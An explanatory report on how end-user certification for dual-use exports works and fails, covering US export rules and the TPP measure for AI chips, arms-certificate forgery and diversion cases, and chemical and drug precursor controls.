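# Trusted end-user certification for dual-use technology: how it works, how it fails, and what that means for AI compute

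## What end-user certification is and why exporting states rely on it

End-user certification is the practice of allowing the export of a sensitive good based on a promise about who will use it and for what. The promise may be a document the buyer signs for a single sale, a standing commitment from a customer the exporting government has vetted in advance, or an assurance from the buyer's own government.

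Exporting states rely on end-user certification because their powers mostly stop at the border. Officials can hold a shipment at the port, fine the exporter and prosecute its directors. Once the goods are abroad, officials cannot search the warehouse without the host country's permission, and they cannot order a foreign owner to send the goods back. From then on, the exporting government's control depends only on what the buyer has promised and what it would lose by breaking that promise.

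A ban would avoid the problem, but for many goods it would stop a large and harmless trade. Most of the goods at issue are dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses their export and lists them on the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Part 772*, the chapter of definitions in the US export regulations, describes dual-use items as having "both commercial and military or proliferation applications" and gives the example of a titanium-coated pump. An engineer may design the pump for a missile, but it can also move corrosive liquids unrelated to rockets.

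The end-user is the person or organisation that finally uses an exported item, as distinct from the buyer of record or a middleman. BIS's *Part 748*, the chapter on licence applications, distinguishes the purchaser, who signs the contract, from the intermediate consignee, who takes possession to deliver the goods, and the ultimate consignee, who receives them abroad. One company can fill several of these roles, but a forwarding agent can never be the end-user. The exporter has to rely on the word of each additional party involved.

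Diversion occurs when an item reaches a user or place, or is put to a purpose, that the exporting state did not authorise. A machine tool that stays in the factory named on the form still counts as diverted if the factory starts using it to make missile parts. Retransfer occurs when the first recipient passes an item on to someone else, whether abroad or in the same country. Exporting states usually prohibit retransfer without their consent.

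### The ordinary export licence

Under an ordinary licence, an exporter asks permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient, and the government decides before the goods ship. In the US system, only a person in the United States may apply to export from there, and the applicant must disclose the names and addresses of all parties to the deal. BIS treats the answers on the form as "continuing representations", so if the facts change while the licence is valid, the applicant must report it, even after the goods have shipped. A licence obtained without the required disclosures is void.

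The terms are tighter for AI chips. BIS requires a purchase order with the application, generally licenses no more than the quantity on that order, and makes the applicant declare the shipment's total computing power.

All of this binds the exporter, who is within reach of the law. But the buyer, who did not apply for the licence, decides where the goods end up. Exporting states have three instruments for binding the buyer as well.

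### Certificates, trusted status and agreements between governments

An end-user certificate is a signed document, given for one transaction, that states who will use an item and for what purpose, and that the recipient will not pass it on without consent. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, describes two ways to word limits on use and transfer in *End User/End Use Controls for Exports of Military-List Equipment*. A negative assurance rules something out, such as re-export without the exporting government's prior consent, while a positive assurance confines the item to a stated use, such as "for national military use" or integration into a specified larger product. That document covers arms, but the group's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) also contains a statement on end-use controls for dual-use items.

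Under US rules, the person who signs for a private buyer must know the facts personally, have authority to bind the company, and have the power to control what happens to the goods. The signatory may not delegate this task. For sales to China, the rules usually require a statement signed and sealed by the Chinese commerce ministry. This applies to every computer that needs a licence, whatever its value, and to other licensed goods worth more than $50,000 in total. A statement can cover more than the single transaction that the definition suggests. A Chinese statement may cover several purchase orders and stays valid until the listed quantities have shipped, while a private buyer's statement can support licence applications for four years after signature.

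The buyer gives the certificate to the exporter, who keeps it on file for BIS. False statements can lead to administrative or criminal action. In practice, these penalties affect people within US jurisdiction most. A foreign signatory mainly risks losing future supply, for example by being placed on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties subject to export restrictions because of security concerns. Even with a certificate, an exporter must disclose anything it knows that contradicts the document, and BIS treats the certificate as only one factor in its decision.

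Trusted status, by contrast, is approval given in advance to a named buyer, who may then receive listed items without a licence for each shipment. The US form is the Validated End-User (VEU) program, created in 2007 and extended to data centres in 2024. The buyer makes its promise to the exporting government when it seeks the status, agrees to on-site reviews, and certifies its intended use to each exporter before the first delivery. If it breaks the promise, the government can revise, suspend or revoke the status. Losing the status can hurt the buyer more than losing one sale, since it may have planned a factory or data centre around easy supply. The drawback is that no official examines each shipment before it leaves. Under the VEU rules, a buyer that is refused the status faces no new licence requirement and can still receive goods under ordinary licences.

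In an agreement between governments, the importing state itself makes the commitment, typically to prevent re-export or police the use of the goods on its territory. In May 2026, the VEU rules allowed for such assurances before the United States approved a data-centre operator for a particular country. That provision came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 rule on worldwide licensing of AI chips. The law firm client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

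A broken agreement leaves the exporting state with no licence-holder to prosecute. The state can protest, or it can stop approving any exports to the recipient country. Such a ban is hard to carry out because it would also punish buyers who kept their word and damage relations with a government whose help the exporting state may need elsewhere.

| Instrument | Who makes the promise | To whom | What it covers | Consequence of a breach |
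|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | The exporter | Its own government | Stated goods to a stated recipient | Void licence; penalties for the exporter |
| End-user certificate | The buyer, sometimes with its government's seal | The exporter and, through it, the exporting government | One transaction, in principle | Penalties where the law reaches; loss of future supply |
| Trusted status | The buyer | The exporting government, then each exporter | Repeated shipments of listed items | Loss or narrowing of the status |
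| Agreement between governments | The importing state | The exporting state | Whatever the two states agree, up to a whole class of trade | Protest, or a halt to approvals for the country |

The instruments also differ in how they relate to the export licence. A certificate supports a licence application, so an official still reviews the deal, whereas trusted status replaces the licence for each shipment. An agreement can support either, and governments often combine the forms. For several classes of controlled goods, for example, an exporter may not use a BIS licence to ship to Hong Kong until it has a copy of a Hong Kong government import licence or a written statement from that government that the goods don't need one.

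### The parts of a scheme

Whatever its legal form, every scheme of this kind has the same working parts: a promise, vetting, checks, a response to change, and withdrawal.

The promise specifies the user, the use and the limits on passing the item on. The exporting state vets the user beforehand to judge whether the promise is believable. Applicants for US validated end-user (VEU) status are reviewed by the End-User Review Committee, which includes representatives of the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The committee considers a company's record of appropriate use, compliance with US export controls, ties to other companies and ability to guard against diversion. It also considers the export controls of the country where the goods will go, because even a careful company is a risk if those controls are lax.

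Checks after delivery include reports, inspection of records, and end-use checks, in which the exporting state visits or makes inquiries to confirm that an item is where it should be and that the recipient is using it as promised. The facts behind an approval may also stop being true as companies acquire new owners, customers and lines of business. Exporting states usually address this by requiring companies to report changes, as the US rules do for both licence applicants and validated end-users. One weakness of this requirement is that the party responsible for reporting a change also has the most to lose from reporting it.

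The other parts of certification are effective only if the government is willing to withdraw it. An inspector who finds a breach achieves little if the government won't act on it, and a buyer who knows this has less reason to keep the promise. The other parts also depend on each other. Even thorough vetting is of little use if the company changes hands the next year, unless someone reports the sale or an inspector notices it.

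### Why AI accelerators fall under these schemes

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The United States began controlling exports of the most powerful ones in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation and its strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology serves the armed forces. A summary by the consultancy KPMG lists military decision-making, weapons design and surveillance among the uses that worried officials.

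AI accelerators are an unusually clear case of dual-use technology. A hospital training a model to read scans and a laboratory training one to guide weapons can buy the same chip and run much the same arithmetic on it. An exporting state can control chips by how powerful they are, but it cannot learn what an owner intends to compute by measuring the chip. It therefore needs information about the owner, which end-user certification is meant to provide.

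Location is part of that question. US rules place countries under a US arms embargo, including China, in Country Group D:5. But a company in one of these countries can buy through a subsidiary elsewhere, so since November 2023 the United States has required a licence for advanced chips going to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that this requirement applies wherever the company itself is located.

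Chips also differ from a machine tool or a drum of chemicals in that their owner can rent out their use over a network to people in other countries. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) accordingly makes some exports to China depend on certifications about how the recipient screens its own customers, including those who only use the chips remotely.

### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

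To decide which chips need this treatment, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). In its simplest form, TPP equals a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. The technical notes in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, give the full formula:

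TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the basic step of the matrix arithmetic in AI models. MacTOPS is multiplied by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS may match the figure on a manufacturer's data sheet. If a chip has several processing units, its total is the sum of their values.

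Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. Many chips can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so without the adjustment a maker could change the result by choosing which figure to quote. In the notes' example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

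The H100, an accelerator from the US company NVIDIA, makes a useful worked example, partly because the data sheet invites a mistake. NVIDIA lists the chip's main version, the H100 SXM, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with a star beside the entry. An NVIDIA data sheet explains the star: the figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that speeds up the calculation when many of the numbers are zero, and the speed without it is half as high. The US rule counts only the speed without sparsity. The sum is therefore:

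- 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second
- 1,979 × 8 = a TPP of 15,832

The 16-bit entry gives the same result, since half of 1,979 is 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 is 15,832. Someone who overlooked the star would get 31,664, twice the true value. The rule that the highest result counts also matters, because on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need, the H100 performs only 67 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 4,288.

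That lower number would have put the chip under the main threshold. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List, whose top tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is 15,832, more than three times that threshold. The tier also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their "performance density", the TPP divided by the area of advanced silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This second test is meant to cover smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers to do the work of big ones.

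TPP is a rough measure because it records a chip's theoretical peak performance and leaves out how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, which often limits real performance. The January 2026 policy on sales to China pairs its TPP ceiling of 21,000 with a separate limit on memory bandwidth. TPP is convenient because it can be added up across chips, so a government can use it to set limits for a whole data centre. The November 2026 rule on remote access does this with a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s.

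## Arms end-user certificates: forged papers, false signatures and broken promises

The arms trade offers the fullest record of how end-user certificates perform. Weapons carry serial numbers, and UN panels and field investigators examine the wars where they turn up, so investigators can trace a diverted rifle back to the exporting state and the certificate in its files. They have found three main kinds of failure: a broker forged the certificate, the certificate was genuine but the people behind it never intended to keep the promise, or a government appears to have made the promise honestly and broken it later. A licensing office that is good at spotting forgeries can still be unable to prevent the other two.

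### How officials draft, sign and check a certificate

Arms officials usually reserve the word "certificate" for a document from a government buying for itself. A private buyer signs an end-user statement, which an authority in the buyer's country should then stamp and sign. Authorities do not always do so, according to *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR and two partner organisations.

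Some importing states have their own template for end-user certificates, while some exporting states insist on theirs. *End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths, 2010), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes Sweden's unusually strict system. The Swedish authorities print the form on banknote paper, the exporter gets the customer to complete it, and a signed copy goes back to the licensing authority through the Swedish embassy in the buyer's country.

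Bromley and Griffiths also compared what three sets of guidelines expect a government's certificate to contain. The European Union, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) all treat the same core as essential:

- the names and addresses of the exporter and the end-user
- the country of final destination
- a description of the goods, with their quantity or value
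- the intended use, and an undertaking to keep to it
- the date, and the signature, name and position of the end-user's representative

All three sets treated a clause against re-export and a promise to confirm delivery as optional. Only the Wassenaar list mentioned consent to on-site verification, also as an option. The Wassenaar Arrangement amended its list in 2022, but the list is still non-binding and treats details of intermediate consignees as optional.

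A senior official of the importing state normally signs the end-user certificate. But in some countries, one authority approves arms imports for state bodies and another approves small-arms imports for civilians, which makes it harder for a foreign licensing officer to know whose signature to expect.

The exporting state then has to authenticate the certificate and verify it. Authentication means checking that the paper is real, for instance by asking the importing government whether the named official signed it. Verification means checking that its contents are true and the stated use is believable, which officials can do by comparing the certificate with sanctions lists, open sources and their own records of past sales.

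The certificate should also specify whether and on what terms the recipient may pass the weapons on. Recipients usually promise not to re-export them without the exporting state's prior consent. Domit and colleagues describe two other common promises: not to re-export them at all, or to do so only as the exporting state has already expressly permitted in the certificate.

### Forged certificates

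In 2002 a UN panel of experts reported on a series of flights to Liberia, then under a UN arms embargo. The panel found that a dealer in Belgrade had supplied some 200 tons of weapons and ammunition, mainly from old Yugoslav stocks (UN News, 2002). The cargo papers listed Nigeria as the destination, but separate flight requests for the same aircraft listed Liberia and described the load as drilling equipment for a diamond mine. The panel obtained the false end-user certificates used in the deal.

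RFE/RL reported that Yugoslav officials followed their normal procedure and sought extra confirmation that Nigeria was the real customer, but that the brokers supplied falsified certificates. The supplier's director insisted that the sale to Nigeria's defence ministry was legal, yet the company refused to show the panel who had paid. Further documents from a broker are weak confirmation, because the broker has the most to gain from a forgery.

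Some forgers start from a real document. In July 2006 the UN experts monitoring the embargo on Côte d'Ivoire obtained a certificate, apparently from Burkina Faso, for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets. A genuine Burkinabe certificate had the same date and reference number, and the experts concluded that the forger had based the false one on it. The broker's stated director was a retired Ukrainian air force officer, apparently a victim of identity theft. Burkina Faso's government later confirmed the forgery, but the experts never identified the real end-user. A reference number is meant to tie a certificate to a single entry in a register, but if nobody checks the register, the number only makes a copy look more convincing.

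Around 2000, few officials seem to have checked certificates against any other source. Human Rights Watch's *No Questions Asked* (2001) describes a front company in Guinea that kept arms broker Victor Bout's network supplied with forged Guinean certificates, which brokers presented in several countries. The organisation blamed the exporting governments as much as the forgers. Asking fewer questions let officials make more sales, and if the weapons later turned up in a place under embargo, their government could still say it had exported them legally.

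Poor paperwork by genuine authorities makes forgery easier. In 2019 Conflict Armament Research (CAR), an organisation that documents weapons in war zones, analysed 75 end-user documents that 15 countries had sent in reply to its tracing requests. Only 35 clearly identified the exporter, and 14 gave the exporter's full address. Nearly half of the certificates had no unique reference number. One authority had issued two documents with the same number five years apart, which Domit and colleagues think is more likely to reflect bad record-keeping than fraud. In a case CAR investigated in 2016, a European state had licensed ammunition on a certificate with the broker's name blacked out. The ammunition later reached an armed group in Sudan.

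All 75 documents came from transfers in which the weapons were diverted, and CAR had no comparable set from transfers without diversion. The sample therefore shows that licensing officials accepted thin paperwork over a 20-year period, but not how much thin paperwork adds to the risk of diversion.

### Genuine certificates, false promises

In July 2000 Ukraine approved the export of 113 tons of ammunition, about five million cartridges, to Côte d'Ivoire. The certificate bore the signature of General Robert Guéï, then head of state. Ukraine said it took steps to authenticate the certificate and sent a representative to accompany the flight. Most of the cargo still went to Liberia on another plane. Human Rights Watch, drawing on a UN panel's report, describes Guéï as a party to the scheme.

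Ukraine had done much of what the guidelines ask, and the signature was real. But authentication only establishes that the right person signed. If that person is involved in the diversion, they will give the same answer when asked again. In another case, Human Rights Watch reports, Burkina Faso's government provided cover for a 68-ton shipment from Ukraine in March 1999, which also ended up in Liberia.

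The deception can also begin with the seller. From 2005 the German gunmaker Heckler & Koch supplied assault rifles and submachine guns to a branch of Mexico's defence ministry, which resold them to Mexican states for their police. The German Foreign Office expected human-rights violations in some of those states. A certificate would normally have named only Mexico as the destination, but the Mexican authorities listed the states whose police were to receive the weapons, to show Germany that the states it was concerned about were not included.

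The lists did not reflect where the weapons went. According to a March 2021 judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), people working for the company prompted the Mexican authorities to leave out the states that worried the Foreign Office. In January 2007, a team leader and a sales agent made a plan to tell the Mexican side which states to name. Between May 2006 and June 2009, weapons and parts worth about €3.7 million went to states that had been deliberately left off the certificates. The local newspaper NRWZ reported that the case involved about 4,500 weapons, some of which reached four troubled states.

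In one of the deals, the sales contract that a certificate had been issued for fell through. The team leader did not tell the licensing ministry, which approved the export based on the old certificate. The company then used the licence for new contracts.

A second German case involved a promise between two companies in the same group. In 2009 the US arm of the gunmaker SIG Sauer won a contract with a US military procurement office to equip Colombia's national police with pistols. The German factory made many of them and shipped them to the United States. In its end-user statements, the US company promised that the pistols would stay in the United States and that it would not re-export them without German consent. According to the BGH judgment of July 2021, the factory shipped 47,262 pistols between April 2009 and April 2011, and the US company sent 38,241 of them on to Colombia.

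The two clerks who filled in the German applications did not know about Colombia, but their managers did. The managers took no interest in what was in the applications, and nobody followed the company's written rules requiring a responsible manager to see each one. The buyer and the seller belonged to the same group and shared an interest in the sale, so the buyer's statement added almost no assurance beyond the exporter's own word.

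### What the certificates were worth in court

German prosecutors could charge the people who had used the false papers, and the judgments depended on how the certificate related to the licence. Heckler & Koch needed two licences for its rifles, one from the economics ministry under the War Weapons Control Act and one from the federal export office under the general foreign trade law.

The trial court found that the list of Mexican states was a precondition for both licences but not part of either. The ministry's licence recorded only that the weapons were destined for Mexico, and they did go there. The BGH rejected the prosecutors' appeal. It held that a licence obtained with a false certificate is unlawful but remains valid until the authority withdraws it. The foreign trade law expressly treats a licence obtained by deception as no licence at all, but the War Weapons Control Act contained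 no such clause, and the judges would not extend a criminal law by analogy. They said it was up to the legislature to close the gap.

The court therefore gave two employees suspended sentences, of 22 and 17 months, under the foreign trade law alone. It acquitted both of them on one count, concerning 370 assault rifles, because nobody had deceived the export office. The office had issued that licence as a formality once the ministry had approved the deal, without seeing the certificate.

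ECCHR's *Explosive Verdict in Germany* (2021) called the decision a landmark that exposed deadly gaps in the country's export controls. If an exporting state cares which police force gets the rifles, it should write that condition into the licence, which is a fairly simple change in drafting.

The SIG Sauer case suggests the difference this makes. Those licences named the United States as the country of final destination, so the trial court in Kiel treated the shipments that went on to Colombia as unlicensed exports and gave three managers suspended sentences. The BGH did not review that finding because the convictions had already become final, so the finding carries less authority than the Heckler & Koch ruling.

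The forfeited money may have mattered more than the sentences. In the SIG Sauer case, the BGH ruled that a company that exports without the necessary licence forfeits all its revenue from the sale, even if an honest application would have succeeded. It upheld orders for €7.4 million against the German manufacturer and €11.1 million against the US company, but sent the order against a successor firm back for a new hearing. The manufacturer had earned a margin of 5 percent on most of the shipments and nothing on the first ten, so it lost many times its profit. The judges said they wanted working internal controls to cost less than breaking the rules. *Mexiko-Verfahren* (Himmelheber, 2024), written after the court settled the last disputed part, reports that Heckler & Koch also had to hand over the full €3.7 million.

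### Promises broken after delivery

In 2003 Switzerland exported more than 225,000 hand grenades to a Middle Eastern country that Domit and colleagues do not name. The buyer had signed a declaration that it would not re-export them. The following year it donated some of them to another government in the region to support counter-terrorism operations. The second government then lost control of the grenades. Swiss media reported them in Syria in 2012, and in 2021 a CAR team documented one in Aleppo Governorate.

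Of all the cases, this one comes closest to an honest mistake. The Swiss declaration did not define re-export or state whether gifts and loans were covered, so the buyer may have believed that a donation was allowed. Switzerland had received no notice of the transfer and considered it diversion. In 2012 it adopted wording that explicitly covers transfers without payment.

Good faith is harder to assume in the case of two batches of attack helicopters. Belarus delivered four Mi-24Ps to the United Arab Emirates in 2014. The following year, observers saw one of them in eastern Libya, at an airbase belonging to the Libyan National Army, a party to the conflict. Libya was under a UN arms embargo, and Belarus told the UN panel on Libya that the UAE had never asked for permission. Czechia exported seven Mi-24Vs to the UAE in 2015 under a licence that barred retransfer. The panel later obtained a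 Libyan National Army procurement contract from early 2017, and seven of the serial numbers in it matched those of the Czech helicopters.

Close allies have broken such promises too. CAR found that countries including the United States and Saudi Arabia had passed on imported weapons, seemingly to Syrian opposition forces, despite written assurances to the original exporters. Islamic State fighters then captured or otherwise acquired some of them. One Bulgarian missile tube left for the United States on 12 December 2015, with a certificate stating that the United States was the end-user. CAR documented it in Ramadi, Iraq, 68 days later, on 18 February 2016. A shorter gap makes it harder to believe that the buyer's plans changed after it signed, but the certificate can't show whether they did.

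Weapons can be diverted even when nobody breaks a promise. Bulgaria legally sold machine guns and rockets to Iraq between 2005 and 2011, and Islamic State took most of them when it captured Mosul in June 2014, according to *Tackling (Arms)Diversion*, an analysis by the Brussels peace research group GRIP. No wording in an end-user certificate would have prevented that, so a licensing officer has to assess whether the buyer intends to keep the weapons and whether it can.

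Neither Domit and colleagues nor Bromley and Griffiths count how often a recipient state faced consequences for a breach. Domit and colleagues list inaction after reported violations among the ways real systems have failed, and they mention no sanction against the UAE over the helicopters. In the German cases, the penalties fell on employees and companies, and the Mexican officials who issued the false certificates did not stand trial in Stuttgart. Domit and colleagues report that Switzerland responded by changing its own requirements.

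Punishing a partner government can also hurt the exporter, and a small exporter such as Bulgaria has little leverage over the United States. The mildest sanction is to consider the breach when assessing the recipient's next application. Belgium has reported that it takes into account how a recipient has respected earlier re-export promises. But among the 70 states whose first reports under the Arms Trade Treaty are public, only 18 arms exporters explicitly mentioned keeping the records this requires, though another 20 implied it.

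### Reforms and the evidence on them

The obvious way to detect a forged certificate is to ask the government that supposedly issued it. Burkina Faso's government disowned the false certificate of 2005, and could presumably have done so before any licence was issued. Sweden makes such contact through its embassies for every sale, while Brazil told the treaty's members that it can validate certificates with the importing government when it sees a risk. A general system has been slow to develop. In 2008 the UN Secretary-General called for an international framework to authenticate and standardise certificates. Seventeen years later, Domit and colleagues were still proposing that states share lists of the officials entitled to sign. Such a list would have exposed many of the forgeries from the Liberian wars, but not the certificate General Guéï signed, because he would have been on the list.

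Governments have made more progress with standard forms. By September 2009, 47 of the 56 OSCE states had exchanged samples of their certificates and related documents. In 2021 the EU agreed on common elements for certificates covering small arms and ammunition. A shared format helps an officer notice when something is missing, and the Swiss grenades show that a loosely worded clause can matter. But almost all of the 75 documents in CAR's sample contained a promise not to re-export, in 19 different wordings, and the weapons were diverted anyway. Many of those documents may predate the reforms, so they are a poor test of the newer forms. The United States raised a more basic objection in 2008, warning that brokers could forge certificates and that countries instead needed inspections before and after shipment.

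With delivery confirmation, the importing state certifies that the goods have arrived. The Small Arms Survey (2008), a research project on the weapons trade, found that the ten leading exporters underused this measure and largely neglected monitoring after delivery. Practice has since improved somewhat. Canada, France and several other states have reported asking for confirmation, at least in risky cases, and Switzerland has inspected exported weapons on site since 2013.

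Confirmation comes from the importing side, so a corrupt government that signs a false certificate can sign a false receipt as well. Confirmation may also come too late. In early 2005, brokers in Bosnia used a Swiss import certificate for 30,000 assault rifles, of which only 4,272 went to Switzerland. Many of the others went to Iraqi government forces. Swiss rules required the holder to prove the import or return the certificate by a deadline. Only after that deadline did the Swiss authorities hear that the broker had cancelled the import, and by then the shipments to Iraq had already taken place. The broker maintained that someone else had used the papers without his knowledge. Bromley and Griffiths wanted importers to report regularly and inspectors to check the reports.

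The best evidence on where weapons end up comes from CAR's field tracing. Its teams record weapons at the point of use, then ask the states that made or exported them for the sales records and certificates. According to GRIP, CAR has documented more than 11,093 diversion cases in 23 countries since 2011. In Expertise France's *Mitigating Risks of Diversion*, a CAR representative said that most of the diversion its teams see happens after delivery to the intended user. This may mean that promises about retransfer and safekeeping deserve more attention than forgery. But the same speaker cautioned that CAR works in war zones, where armies lose weapons on the battlefield, so its cases are not a fair sample of the arms trade.

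Tracing cannot supply a failure rate either, because nobody knows how many certified weapons stayed where they should. Still, without it Bulgaria might never have learned where its missile tube went. But tracing depends on the paperwork that licensing officials accept, and an investigator who finds a certificate with no exporter's name or reference number has little to follow. Tracing can also start late. The trail of the Swiss grenades was already 18 years old when CAR reached Aleppo.

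## Chemical precursor certificates: when the buyer's government must vouch

Investigators could trace the Swiss grenades to Aleppo because a grenade keeps its markings until it explodes. A chemical precursor, the starting material for another product, leaves no such trail, since the factory uses it up whatever it makes. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and textile dyes, but Iraq also used it to make mustard gas, a blister agent. Some of the phosphorus compounds used to make pesticides can also be used to make nerve agents.

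Precursor chemicals are hard to check after delivery because legitimate use consumes them. A factory that received ten tons of solvent last year and has none left may have used it all to make ink. To find out, an inspector would have to compare the factory's purchases with its output, using records the factory itself kept. Controls on precursors therefore apply mainly before shipment, and two treaties, one on chemical weapons and one on drugs, assign much of the work to the buyer's government.

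### The Convention's schedules and its certificate

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 holds the weapons agents and their closest precursors, which have "little or no use for purposes not prohibited", according to a WTO guide to the transfer rules. A member state may export Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member. Schedule 2 holds chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry produces in bulk.

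A member state may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a country outside the Convention, but the treaty text, which Acts Online reproduces, obliges it to ensure that the buyer uses them only for permitted purposes. The main tool is a certificate from the buyer's government. The US version of the rule, eCFR's *End-Use Certificate reporting requirements under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, works as follows:

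1. The exporter checks the chemical against the list of Schedule 3 chemicals, and the destination against the list of member states.
2. The buyer obtains an End-Use Certificate from its own government. The foreign ministry issues it, or another agency that the government has designated.
3. The certificate gives the types and quantities of the chemicals, their specific end-use, and the name and full address of each end-user. It also contains two undertakings: that the chemicals will serve only purposes the Convention allows, and that nobody will transfer them to another end-user or end-use.
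4. The exporter must have the certificate from the buyer before shipping.
5. The exporter sends a copy to BIS no later than seven days after the export.

The ban on retransfer is stricter than in most arms certificates, which usually let the recipient pass goods on with the exporting state's consent. BIS also publishes a list of the foreign agencies that can issue the certificate, much like the list of authorised signatories that Domit and colleagues want for arms.

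The weak point is the timing, because BIS may first see the certificate a week after the ship has left. The chemical may still need an export licence, and officials would review that application before shipment, but the certificate is sent separately. One certificate can also cover many shipments to the same buyer, up to the stated total. The section of the rules that creates the certificate does not require anyone to ask the foreign ministry whether it issued the document.

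Some exporters' forms don't call for the buyer's government to vouch. Under the Kosovo government's *End-User Statements for Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 3 Chemicals*, the end-user provides the statement and may write it on company letterhead. Such a statement would be much easier to forge than a document from a named ministry.

### A certificate for four countries, and a ban

The Convention's certificate now covers very few destinations. In 2025 the Convention had 193 members, and only four UN states were not parties to it: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Schedule 3 shipments between members do not need the certificate, though they may still need an ordinary licence.

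Schedule 2 chemicals once came under the same system. The US rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* at first required certificates for exports to non-members, then banned trade with them in both directions after 28 April 2000. With a ban, officials do not have to judge a foreign government's promise. The ban probably also gave some governments a reason to join, since only members could keep buying. The lost trade was tolerable because the volumes were modest. A similar ban on Schedule 3 would cut off ordinary manufacturers in Egypt or Israel from bulk chemicals they are entitled to use.

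A ban still depends on the exporter declaring the true destination, which is where controls on thiodiglycol broke down in the 1980s.

### Iraq and Iran: the wrong destination on the papers

During the Iran-Iraq War, the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than a thousand tons of thiodiglycol. Iraqi forces used mustard gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians. In December 2005, a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years, and the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it to 16 and a half in 2009. The judges acquitted him of complicity in genocide.

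Part of the supply came from Alcolac, a chemical manufacturer in Baltimore. Alcolac also sold thiodiglycol to traders who sent it on to Iran, so it supplied both sides of the war. In 1989 it pleaded guilty to breaking US export law over the Iranian shipments. The United States already required a licence to export thiodiglycol to either country, but the export papers named other destinations, where the rules were looser.

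In these cases, the declared destination was false. No treaty yet required the buyer's government to vouch for the chemical, so there was no government certificate to forge or check. A certificate probably would not have helped with Iraq, because the government was the customer. A foreign ministry's signature offers some protection against a private company trying to deceive its own government. If the state is running the weapons programme, the ministry will sign, as General Guéï did for the cartridges that went to Liberia.

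### Syria: no licence at all

In the Belgian case, the exporters never had the necessary licences. From September 2013, EU sanctions required a licence to export concentrated isopropanol to Syria. Isopropanol is a common solvent and disinfectant that can also be used to make the nerve agent sarin. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) draws on the court summons issued to three Flemish companies. According to the summons, 24 shipments went to Syria and Lebanon between May 2014 and December 2016 without the required licences. They contained 165 tonnes of isopropanol, 96 of them for Syria, plus 219 tonnes of acetone and smaller amounts of two other chemicals.

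Customs officers found out only after the chemicals had left that the licences were missing. The companies said they had acted in good faith and had been supplying private Syrian firms for over a decade. They also said that the customs database of legal requirements was out of date, and that officers had scanned every export to Syria and never refused one of theirs. If this is right, Belgium was inspecting the shipments without noticing that they lacked licences. The trade was also easy to find in UN statistics, which showed Belgium as the only EU country still selling this class of chemical to Syria.

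An honest application would probably have failed, since the Flemish authorities refused a licence to export other dual-use chemicals to Syria in October 2016. Belgian customs had no indication that anyone used the isopropanol to make sarin, and knew only of its use in the paint industry.

The Antwerp court convicted all three companies in February 2019. Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), a law firm's note on the case, lists fines of €346,443, €500,000 and €75,000, but only €200,000 of the total was immediately payable. One manager received a suspended sentence of four months and another a sentence of twelve months. In 2021 a Rotterdam court also convicted the manager of a Dutch wholesaler for exporting 128,000 litres of acetone to Syria in breach of the sanctions, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2021).

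The Convention's certificate would have made no difference here, because isopropanol is in none of the three schedules and Syria joined the Convention in October 2013. Iraq and Iran are now members too, so the certificate no longer applies to any of the countries in these cases. The cases don't show how well it works for the four remaining non-members.

### Drug precursors: asking the other government directly

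The record on drug precursors is much fuller, because governments exchange notices about tens of thousands of shipments a year. The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking controls 51 chemicals, including ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which have legitimate medical uses but are also raw materials for methamphetamine. Under Article 12, an importing government can demand notice of shipments before they leave. Since 2006, governments have exchanged these notices through PEN Online, a system run by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the drug treaties.

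The exporting authority enters details of the planned shipment and the companies involved. The importing authority can then look up the buyer, check whether it ever issued an import permit, and object. As with the Convention's certificate, the buyer's government vouches for the deal, but its answer no longer passes through the buyer or a broker.

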